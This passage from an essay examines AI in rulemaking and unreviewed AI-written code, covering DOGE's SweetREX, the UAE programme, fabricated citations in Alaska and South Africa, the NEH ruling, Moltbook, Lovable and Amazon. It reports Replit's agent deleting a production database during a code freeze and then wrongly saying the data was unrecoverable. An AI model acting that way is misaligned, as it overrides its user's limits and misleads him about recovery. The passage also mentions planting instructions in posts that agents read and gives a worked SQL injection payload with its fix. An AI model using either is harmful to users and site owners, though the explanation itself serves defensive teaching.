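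Sorting comments by machine is an old practice and less risky than drafting. The law professor Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. But labeling comments as support or opposition is of limited use, because comments are not votes. An engineer might write to support the tank-car rule but warn that a valve it requires will fail below minus 30 degrees. A model could correctly label the letter "supports" and file it with 5,000 others. The label would then hide the warning about the valve, which is the part the agency has a legal duty to answer.

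### SweetREX, a tool for repealing rules

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025, wanted to use AI to remove regulations. Its tool, SweetREX, is named after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. According to beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, which excerpts a report by the magazine WIRED, Sweet told colleagues that the tool ran primarily on Gemini.

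FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* draws on documents that a legal group obtained through freedom-of-information requests to describe how the SweetREX tool was meant to work at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool would compare all of the department's regulations with legal criteria, including the 2024 Supreme Court decision against deference to agencies, and recommend "keep, delete, or partial delete" for each one. Attorneys would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision.

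DOGE also wanted AI to write the paperwork for deregulation. *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025), by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favours deregulation, quotes a DOGE presentation of 1 July 2025 about a tool that "automatically drafts all submission documents for attorneys to edit". According to the presentation, the tool can also analyse and answer more than 100,000 public comments, while the agency's policy and legal teams make all the decisions.

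On paper this keeps people in charge, but the instructions to HUD's staff weaken their control. Staff were to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case" and enter any disagreement, with a rationale, in a spreadsheet. Suppose the tool recommends deleting 400 sections and five people have a week to respond. Each person has 80 sections to consider, or 16 a day, which allows half an hour per section. Agreeing takes no time, but defending a section could take an afternoon of research into why the department adopted it. Any section that nobody gets to will go forward for deletion, and the spreadsheet will look the same as if all five people had read everything and agreed. If sections were instead kept unless staff approved their deletion, an empty cell would mean that nobody had checked yet.

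A bad proposal to delete a regulation would not take effect at once, since a repeal normally needs a full rulemaking. But the AI tool that proposed the deletion would also write the agency's reasons for it.

The presentation's time estimates also suggest that DOGE did not know the work well. It estimated that reviewing more than 100,000 comments would take human staff about 36 hours, or 2.4 hours with SweetREX, a saving of 93 percent. Thirty-six hours allows about 1.3 seconds per comment, which a few people could manage only if nearly all the comments were copies of a form letter. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the review often took weeks, even for rules that the department wanted out quickly. SweetREX could therefore save more time than DOGE claimed, but only if 2.4 hours of machine analysis with some human review finds what weeks of reading would, and nobody has published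 a test of that.

How much agencies have used SweetREX is uncertain. According to an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations and "reportedly" to write every deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. FedScoop's source, who knows the HUD documents, said they don't show whether the department has written or rescinded any rule because of the tool. HUD does not list SweetREX in its public inventory of AI uses, and its press office did not answer FedScoop's questions. None of these accounts identifies a repeal that went wrong.

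### The United Arab Emirates' programme

In April 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, vice-president of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, said that AI would help write the country's new laws and revise old ones. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would run the project. *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes the government's plans for a database linking laws to court judgments and data from public services, so that AI can track how each law affects society and suggest amendments. Officials projected that the system could speed up legislation by as much as 70 percent.

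If the 70 percent figure refers to a cut in the time needed, a law that now takes ten months will take three, but if it refers to a rise in pace, the same law will take nearly six. Either way, the figure was a forecast. A month after the announcement, the UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) still described the system in the future tense, as one expected to shorten the legislative cycle "from months to weeks". Human legislators would approve and issue the laws.

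In January 2026 the government presented a white paper on the project at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It proposes a "unified regulatory digital twin", a live, machine-readable copy of all the country's legislation, regulations and case law. Officials could use it to find which laws apply to a situation or where two provisions conflict, and AI would draft new text for review within limits humans set. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, the white paper puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law". This is a better aim than speed, though it is in some tension with the 70 percent speed-up. None of these accounts identifies a law the system has drafted or any time it has saved.

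The Secretariat also wants to connect regulations directly to government databases to monitor and enforce them immediately. A badly worded law would then take effect as bad code does in a ticket machine, with no official or judge to soften it first. The Secretariat also plans to simulate a regulation's effects before issuing it, which could help. For a law granting free bus travel to people "over 65", a simulation that used the population register could show how many 65-year-olds the wording might leave out. Legislatures rarely get a warning like that, and simulation may be the part of the programme most worth copying.

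### A defence of AI-generated law

The best-known defence of the idea is *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier. It responds to the UAE's announcement but doesn't accept the government's reasons.

The essay first argues that human drafters make mistakes too. One badly worded phrase in the 900-page Affordable Care Act nearly brought down the American health-care reforms in 2015. The Supreme Court upheld them after reading the phrase alongside the rest of the Act and concluding that Congress could not have meant it literally. The example is a fair warning against comparing chatbots with perfect drafters, but it does not show whether chatbots or people make more mistakes. The Court's approach also works when people have designed the law as a whole. If a model wrote the whole text and nobody settled the policy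 first, the surrounding provisions would be a poorer guide to what the legislature intended.

The essay's main precedent is Ohio, which began using AI in 2020 to revise its administrative law. Jon Husted, then the lieutenant governor, claims that the project removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. The project started more than two years before ChatGPT's release and was meant to find text the state could cut. A person can check a suggested cut by reading the passage, but checking a new rule is much harder because the reader also has to think of what is missing. Husted's figure also doesn't measure how many of the deleted words turned out to matter.

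One objection to the UAE's emphasis on speed is that drafting is rarely what delays a law, because people still have to bargain over it and agree on it, even in a small group of monarchic elites. This seems right for statutes. It is less true of American regulations, where the agency itself must write hundreds of pages of justification, so DOT's enthusiasm makes more sense.

In their view, AI's real advantage is sophistication, because it could write provisions for dozens or even thousands of special cases where a human drafter would write one general rule. Their chief worry is that powerful people would use this to get exactly what they want in each case, partly through what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect. For example, a new tax on delivery companies might exempt any firm with between 40 and 45 vans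 and a depot opened before 2019. This sounds like relief for small businesses, but if only one company in the country fits the description, only its owner benefits. A careful reader might catch one such clause on its own but would be unlikely to catch it among a thousand others.

The defence is weakest here because a law with a thousand special cases takes far more reading than a law with one rule, and AI does not by itself add readers. The benefit that the essay values most would therefore make unreviewed adoption more likely. The essay does recommend safeguards. It says that Ramiro Rosário, the Porto Alegre councillor, should have disclosed ChatGPT's role before the vote, and it favours using AI in the UAE to gather the public's views on proposed laws. The second proposal is important because the UAE has no direct elections of legislators, and few people outside the government can insist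 on a change to a draft.

### Official policies with invented references

Journalists have caught governments publishing policies with invented references, and these are the clearest cases of officials trusting a model's output without checking it.

In 2024 Alaska's education department drafted a resolution on mobile phones in schools. A spokesperson, Bryan Zadalis, wrote the text, and the education commissioner, Deena Bishop, put it into a generative AI tool to look for more sources. The department posted a version online before a state board of education meeting. *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (Juneau Empire, 2024), a report by the Alaska Beacon's Claire Stremple, found that four of the posted version's six citations were to nonexistent articles in real journals. The web address for a supposed study of phone bans and student performance led to an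 article called "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook".

The Beacon asked the department for the studies. The department replaced the citations online, and Zadalis first said many of them had been "placeholders" during drafting. Bishop later said she had noticed the error before the meeting and sent board members the correct citations. But the version she said they voted on still contained false material, and the board adopted it. That version cited a fictitious 2019 study for the claim that students in schools with phone restrictions had less stress and better academic results. The replacement citation led to a real study of mental health, which did not look at academic results and found no direct correlation between phone use and depression or loneliness.

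The correction shows a deeper problem than the invented titles, because the department kept the claim and looked for a different source to cite for it. The new source was real, but the claim was still unsupported. Someone who checked only that each reference existed would have passed the corrected version. The policy might still be a good one, and Bishop said the incident had caused no discernible harm. The resolution only required the department to write a model policy on restricting phones.

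South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI in two steps, on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April (Nozulela, 2026, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*). News24 then discovered that the draft cited academic sources that did not exist. The communications department investigated and confirmed this, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. At least 10 percent of the academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them (Reuters, 2026, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*).

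The consequences have been more serious than in Alaska. ITWeb (2026), a South African technology news site, reports that the department suspended two officials as a precaution while it investigated. The department planned to send a revised policy to Cabinet by November 2026 and to publish it for comment in January 2027. If that schedule holds, a few false references, six by ITWeb's highest count, will have delayed the policy by about nine months. The draft had no legal force, and the consultation gave outsiders a chance to find the false references before the policy was adopted. But Cabinet had approved the draft twice without catching them, though a reporter could do so by searching for the titles.

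In both cases a journalist discovered the errors after officials had put the text online. Invented titles probably come to light more often than other errors because they can be proved false in a few minutes and make a good story. It takes longer to show that a real study does not support the sentence citing it, as in Alaska's corrected resolution, and such an error causes little embarrassment. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often AI-drafted policies contain other kinds of mistakes.

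### How a court would test an AI-drafted rule

A binding US regulation that cites an invented study could be challenged in court, where arbitrary-and-capricious review would apply. Under that test, the agency must have examined the relevant data and given a satisfactory explanation for its action, regardless of whether a person or an AI drafted the rule.

The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), closely parallels DOGE's project because it concerned a repeal by an agency within the Transportation Department. The agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the requirement because it doubted that the belts would save many lives. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. A model that drafts a repeal could easily leave out an alternative like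 this, particularly if its instructions make elimination the default. The draft would still read well, so only a reviewer who knew the subject would notice the omission.

The agency must also defend the rule with the reasons and evidence it had when it acted. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation points out that judges have withdrawn and corrected opinions containing apparent AI errors, but an agency usually cannot replace the reasoning and record it published with the final rule.

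Suppose that DOT now wants to let railways inspect tank-car brakes once a year instead of twice. Gemini drafts a preamble citing a study which found that yearly inspections catch just as many faults, and the study doesn't exist. What happens next depends on who finds out and when:

- If a DOT engineer looks for the study before publication, the department removes it and asks whether anything else supports the change.
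- If a commenter reports that the study can't be found, the department has to deal with the objection before it issues the final rule.
- If the error comes out in a lawsuit, the judge will ask what else in the record supports yearly inspections. Real inspection data might save the rule, because the law tells courts to take account of whether an error did any damage. If the study was the only support, the rule will probably fall, and the department's lawyers can't rescue it with a real study that they found afterwards.

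In the last case, railways may have inspected their brakes half as often for a year or more. A court ruling that set the rule aside would come too late to prevent any accident during that time.

Some critics think AI creates a further difficulty because nobody can see how a model reached its conclusions. Lauren McFerran, who directs a technology institute at the union federation AFL-CIO, told a panel that such a "black box" could be a problem for a judge who must decide whether the agency reasoned properly. This worry seems weaker when a model drafts a preamble and an expert checks each step against the evidence, because the judge can read the reasons on the page and it hardly matters how the first draft was produced. It seems stronger when a model decides which of 50,000 comments the agency's staff will see, because there may be no written reasons for the judge to review.

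Ascher argues that agencies may not simply proofread a rule written by a model, though this argument is still untested. Ascher also says that an agency must give a full analytical defence of any model it uses to inform a rule, and that it may not make up its mind on important matters before hearing the public. A department that asks a model to justify a decision it has already made could have trouble meeting the second requirement, even if the output is accurate.

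### The humanities grants ruling

The closest thing to a test so far is a ruling of 7 May 2026, which concerned cancelled grants rather than a regulation. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds historical and literary work. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, explains in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) how two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, chose which grants to end.

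NEH's staff had first rated the grants made since January 2021 for any connection with subjects that President Trump's orders disfavoured, such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). For each grant that the staff had marked as having no such connection, Fox pasted the short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to answer in less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

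ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes as related to DEI, with a rationale that ended in "#DEI". It did the same for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that they would give insight into Jewish thought, and for a plan to digitise books with movable flaps, which it described as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fox put ChatGPT's answers into the spreadsheets that the government used to cancel grants.

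McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have worked out which answer its users wanted and supplied it. This is plausible, but nobody tested it, and the wording of the question explains much of the result. Almost any work in the humanities relates "at all" to some group of people, so a tired human clerk given the same instruction and the same two-sentence descriptions might also have said yes to many of these projects, though the clerk might have asked what the question meant.

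Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, saw the rationales but did not know that ChatGPT had written them. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose rationale showed no link to DEI, but added in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. When questioned later, he agreed that several of the rationales made no sense. He had read at least some of them closely enough to object, so his review failed partly because he lacked the power to stop the decision.

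McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. It had punished disfavoured viewpoints, violating the First Amendment. It had selected grants to cancel by race, sex and similar characteristics, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. And DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH's grants. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, she permanently barred the government from carrying out the cancellations.

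The government had tried to separate its decisions from ChatGPT's answers, saying the answers merely provided context. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that McMahon understood this as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". An agency that tried to blame a model for a false statement in a rule would probably fail too. The ruling settles who is responsible for the text, but not how closely an official must read a draft before adopting it.

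McMahon did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. Recent Supreme Court orders send many disputes over grant money to a different court, which cast doubt on whether her court could hear that claim. She did not need to resolve the matter because the plaintiffs won on other grounds. Someone who challenges a regulation is not asking for grant money, so this obstacle shouldn't arise, and a court could reach the question she left open.

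Her handling of the evidence may matter more for future rules. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025, McMahon held that a court must see everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, and ordered the government to produce more. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the prompts and answers. A challenger to a regulation could cite this order to ask for an agency's prompts, but could not count on getting them. Agencies normally keep drafts and internal deliberations out of the record, and McMahon had unusual grounds to look further because the first 27 documents did not explain how the government had selected the grants. A judge would have much less reason to ask who had written a rule if it came with a fluent 200-page preamble.

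## Software released without anyone reading the code

Unlike a federal regulation, which at least a few outsiders read before it takes effect, a program written by a model can reach the public without any outsider reading it. Models now write a large part of the world's new code, and several well-documented incidents have involved code that the person releasing it had not read.

### How much code models write

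AI generates 75 percent of Google's new code, up from half the previous autumn, according to the company's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts the share at 25 percent in October 2024. The rise was steeper at Anthropic, which makes Claude. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

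The two companies may not be counting the same thing. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders' estimate, which includes scripts and experiments, is 90 percent or more. Pichai gives no definition, so his figure might include both line endings that AI suggested and code from whole tasks that engineers handed over to it. Both companies also sell coding models and benefit from a high number. Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* that found a lower share elsewhere, with AI writing about 29 percent of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code.

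None of these percentages measures how much code goes unread. Pichai describes the 75 percent as "approved by engineers", so officially the unreviewed share at Google is zero. But approval doesn't show how closely an engineer read the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it can be merged. When the company ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had already missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but the test also implies that the tool would have missed about two-thirds of them.

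The main constraint on reviewing code is the time it takes to read it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If reviewing a colleague's daily output once took an hour, it would now take eight hours at the same reading speed. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines, and the company acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck. GitHub received about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Many commits are trivial or automatic, but the time people spend reading code can't have grown nearly as fast.

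### From a description to a live service

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described pasting error messages back into the chat until the errors went away, and thought this was good enough for throwaway weekend projects. Other people have since used the method for services that hold users' personal data.

App builders such as Lovable and Replit let people who have never programmed release software without reading its code. Suppose the organiser of a running club asks for a site where members can log in and see their own training times. A model writes the pages, which run in each visitor's browser. The members' names, phone numbers and times go into a hosted database, often one run by the company Supabase. The organiser tries the site, asks for a colour change and publishes it, and anyone with the address can then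 use it.

The page in the browser requests data straight from the database, using a key that every visitor receives. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, explains that the key is safe to expose if the database has row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each requester may read or change. Suppose a member called Ana opens her page, which requests her row, and she edits the request in her browser to ask for every row instead. A database with a proper rule would still return only her row, but without that rule it would return the whole club's phone numbers, even to a stranger who had never logged in.

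The organiser can't discover this by trying the site, because Ana sees only her own times in both versions, since the page requests only hers. To find the problem, someone has to read the database's rules or deliberately send it an improper request, and an organiser who doesn't know the rules exist will do neither.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which are models with tools for actions such as posting messages or running commands. It became popular in January 2026. Its founder said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and had only supplied a vision of its architecture.

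Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the database key within minutes. They queried the database for a few agents' credentials without logging in, and it returned them. Moltbook had no row-level security, so the key that every visitor received gave full access to about 4.75 million records. These included 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents and 1.5 million tokens, each of which would have let its holder post as one of the agents. Some of the private messages contained keys to people's paid OpenAI accounts.

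The researchers could also rewrite any post on the site, and proved it by changing one. This was arguably worse than the leak, because thousands of agents read Moltbook's posts and an attacker could have planted instructions in them for the agents to follow.

Moltbook's team fixed the problem in under three hours, faster than any legislature could, but needed four rounds of fixes. The first two closed the tables Wiz had listed, but anyone could still edit posts. After the third, Wiz found another open table with 29,631 more email addresses. A developer who knew the site's tables and was supposed to read each one could probably have closed them all at once.

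Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed and reports no theft by anyone else, so the only known harm is that the data was exposed. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so it was not hard to find, and someone less scrupulous could have found it first.

Wiz traces the exposure of Moltbook's database to a single setting. An experienced programmer could have forgotten it too, and programmers were leaving databases open to the internet before they had chatbots. But a programmer who writes the code that connects a site to its database at least has an occasion to think about who else can connect. Moltbook's founder delegated the coding and so lost that occasion. One unauthorised request would have revealed the fault, but nobody seems to have sent one before launch.

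### The same flaw across apps built with Lovable

The flaw had already appeared on a larger scale the year before. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes finding it in March 2025 in Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. By changing one request, he obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script to test the 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them, about 10 percent, they found database addresses without adequate access rules. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services.

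The 10 percent could be too low, because the script examined only home pages and did not log in anywhere. It could also overstate the danger, since Palmer doesn't say how many of the 170 projects exposed sensitive data. He also didn't scan a similar set of sites written by hand, so the figure can't be used to show that models are worse than people at protecting data. Controlled tests of generated code are better suited to that comparison. Palmer worked at Replit, which competes with Lovable, but an engineer at Palantir independently found the same weakness and announced in April that he had extracted people's debts, home addresses and keys. Palmer calls this active exploitation, though it seems more like a public demonstration than a theft.

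Lovable's first remedy, in late April, was a security scan that, according to Palmer, tested only whether an access rule existed, not whether it was correct. The running club's site could pass such a scan with a rule that lets everybody read everything. In May, Palmer went back to Linkable and found that the database now applied rules to logged-in users, but it stopped applying them when he removed the part of the request that identified the user. He could also add a record for himself marked "paid" without paying.

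Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, notes the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the corresponding entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10.

The contract leaves reviewing to the customer, but an app builder appeals most to people who can't program, and they can't judge an access rule any better than the rest of the code. Palmer suspected that many of them did not fully understand the settings. Lovable's position would be reasonable if its customers were professional programmers, who normally take responsibility for what they publish.

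A freelance programmer might forget the same rule on a client's site, but the next freelancer would probably remember it. An app builder with an unsafe default can repeat the omission for many customers. The company that makes the app builder can therefore do more than any customer to prevent it, by having the database refuse all requests until someone specifies who may read what.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

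Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, spent 12 days in July 2025 building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change, but the agent deleted his production database, which held the live data. According to SFist (2025), the agent had standing instructions from him to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

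Lemkin then asked whether he could restore the data, and the agent wrongly answered that Replit's rollback function would not work in this case. LatestLY reproduces his later post saying that the rollback had worked, and Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. The lasting harm seems to have been small, but if he had believed the answer, he might have given up on recoverable data.

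The agent's apology, in which it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", is poor evidence of what went wrong, though it received much press attention. A model produces an explanation of its past behaviour the same way it produces any other text, and Lemkin had been pressing the agent for one. In the same exchange, quoted by Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", which is hard to reconcile with a 12-day experiment.

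Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and that this should never be possible. Software teams normally keep a separate copy of the database for experiments, so that mistakes don't affect production data. Lemkin's agent had access to the production database, and he had restricted it only through instructions in the prompt, which make an action less likely but don't prevent it. A permission setting would have made the database reject the command whatever the agent had written.

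Masad called the incident unacceptable, and Replit began separating the two kinds of database automatically. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

People delete production databases too. Lemkin recalled that the first rule his technology chief taught him was never to touch one, presumably because people had made that mistake before. But an employee who had just been told about a freeze would probably have asked before deleting anything. This case is also a borderline example of unread code, because the harmful text was a command that the agent ran immediately. A reviewer could have stopped it only if the system had paused for approval.

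### Amazon's outages and the dispute over their cause

Lemkin was experimenting alone, but Amazon has thousands of engineers and long-established procedures for releasing software. The Financial Times has twice linked outages at Amazon to AI tools, and Amazon published a rebuttal each time.

The first dispute concerned Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter said that in mid-December 2025 engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

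Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and that this could have happened with any tool or with manual work. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The newspaper also reported a second incident, which an AWS spokesperson said took place elsewhere in Amazon.

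The two accounts of the December incident are compatible, because Amazon's reply doesn't mention what Kiro did and the newspaper's account doesn't rule out a misconfigured role. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a digest of the coverage, adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an engineer asked to fix a live system would rarely choose to start by deleting it. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that no second person reviewed the December change.

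The second dispute followed a worse failure in early March 2026, when Amazon's shop went down for nearly six hours and customers could not check out or see prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, and that Amazon attributed the failure to a software deployment. The Financial Times then reported on an internal note about a "trend of incidents" in recent months. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the newspaper had seen two versions of the note. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and someone had deleted the reference before the meeting where staff discussed the outages.

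Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool, and that none had involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems then allowed the error to spread further than it should have. It also denied a report that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

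The public evidence doesn't establish whether AI-written code caused the six-hour outage, so it would be wrong to cite the outage as damage done by such code. The deleted line may have been embarrassing, or it may have been wrong. Amazon has the full records, but it also sells Kiro and, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, wanted 80 percent of its developers to use the tool every week. Roytburg does report, from documents obtained by CNBC, that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, told staff that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

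Even by Amazon's account, an engineer acted on a model's advice without checking it, and no code reviewer would see that advice. An engineer who read the wiki directly might have made the same mistake, since old documentation often misleads people. But they could have noticed that the page was years old or described a system that no longer existed, and a confident summary can easily leave out such clues.

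### A script that judged veterans' contracts

Software that runs without errors can also do harm by giving officials wrong answers. In June 2025, ProPublica reported on a script that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, had written with AI assistance at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The script sent the text of the department's contracts to a model to identify those the department could cancel, and it labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable".

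The script gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each document, or roughly 2,500 words. Government contracts often begin with pages of standard terms, so the model may never have received the part that described the work. The model also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

A spot check would have exposed the false values quickly. Anyone who sorted the list by value should have found it odd that a thousand contracts for different services were each priced at $34 million, for a total of $34 billion. The department could also have compared the figures with its own payment records. Reading the script would have revealed the 10,000-character limit, but not the false values, which appeared only in the output.

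ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The script may not have caused these cancellations, because staff were supposed to vet its results and may have had other reasons to cancel. Lavingia said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output.

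A human programmer could easily have set the same limit to save money, so the flaw was not unique to AI-assisted code. A clerk who received only the first few pages of a contract would probably have asked for the rest. The script returned a verdict on every contract, and the list did not show which verdicts were based on only part of the text.

### Tests in place of reading

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun in July 2026 is a more favourable case for code that people have not read line by line. Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs, and Sumner originally wrote it in a language called Zig. A port rewrites a program in another language, in this case Rust, while keeping its behaviour the same. Sumner's port relied on tests instead of line-by-line reading to check the new code.

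A port suits this approach because the old program shows what the new one should do. If a test gives both versions the date "30 February" and the old one reports an error while the new one returns 2 March, the programmer knows that they behave differently without having read the code of either. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a machine can run, also rejects many kinds of memory error before the tests start.

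Moltbook's founder had no earlier version to compare the new code with. A test that strangers could not read the database would have taken a few lines, but someone would have had to think of writing it. Sumner already had many tests from years of earlier work on Bun. A port can still fail on an input that no test covers, or give correct answers while using twice as much memory as the original. If nobody reads the code, users will be the first to find these defects.

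## How often generated code is wrong or insecure

Tests like those for Bun can show that a program works, but they are much less likely to reveal vulnerabilities (flaws that let someone do or see what they should not), because ordinary use rarely triggers them. Researchers therefore test separately whether generated code works and whether an attacker can misuse it. On one demanding set of tasks, the best models now write working code more than 80 percent of the time, but code that also passes the security tests less than 40 percent of the time.

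### A search box that leaks the database

Suppose the organiser of the running club asks a model for a search box where people can look up race times by name. The model might write this in Python:

```python
query = "SELECT name, time FROM results WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

Here `name` stands for whatever the visitor typed. If Ana types her name, the program pastes it between the quotation marks, and the database receives this command:

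```sql
SELECT name, time FROM results WHERE name = 'Ana'
```

It returns her times. The organiser tries a few more names, gets the right answers and publishes the page.

Then a stranger types `' OR '1'='1` into the box. The program pastes that in as well:

```sql
SELECT name, time FROM results WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The stranger's first quotation mark closes the text early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the database returns the whole table. Race times aren't sensitive, but the same attack can expose other tables. The entry `' UNION SELECT name, phone FROM members --` adds every member's phone number to the results, and its two hyphens make the database ignore the leftover quotation mark. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of the query.

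The repair takes one line:

```python
db.execute("SELECT name, time FROM results WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database now receives the command and the name separately, and it treats the name as text no matter what it contains. The stranger's entry becomes a search for a runner called `' OR '1'='1`, which finds no match.

Both versions give Ana the same answer and meet the organiser's request. The only clue in normal use is that the unsafe version fails on a search for O'Brien, because the apostrophe also closes the text early. An experienced programmer would use the placeholder without being told, but the organiser can't ask for it without knowing the problem exists.

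### The early studies of coding assistants

Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first large tests of the security of generated code, using GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. About 40 percent of the completions contained a vulnerability, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). That figure is not an estimate for code in general, because Pearce and colleagues chose programming situations in which a known type of weakness could easily arise. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tasks involved about 20 lines in a single file and covered 18 types of weakness, and that the test did not check whether the code worked.

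Perry and colleagues (2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet trusted their code more. This is in a way a worse result than the Copilot figure, because a programmer who distrusts a completion can still correct it.

### Features that a programmer once got wrong

Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark, SusVibes, from vulnerabilities that had been fixed in open-source projects. For each one, they took the version of the code just before the fix and had an agent remove the feature that contained the flaw. The agent under test receives a request for that feature, with no mention of the flaw, and has to write it again inside the full project. Functional tests check that the feature works, and security tests taken from the original fix check that the flaw is absent. The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness, and the reference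 solutions average 175 lines.

One task involves the password-checking function in Django, a framework for building websites. When an account has no usable password, the safe version runs a fake check so that the reply takes as long as any other. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 left out the fake check and returned at once. Its function gave the right answer every time, and hardly anyone would notice the flaw by using the site. But an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist and then send their owners phishing emails.

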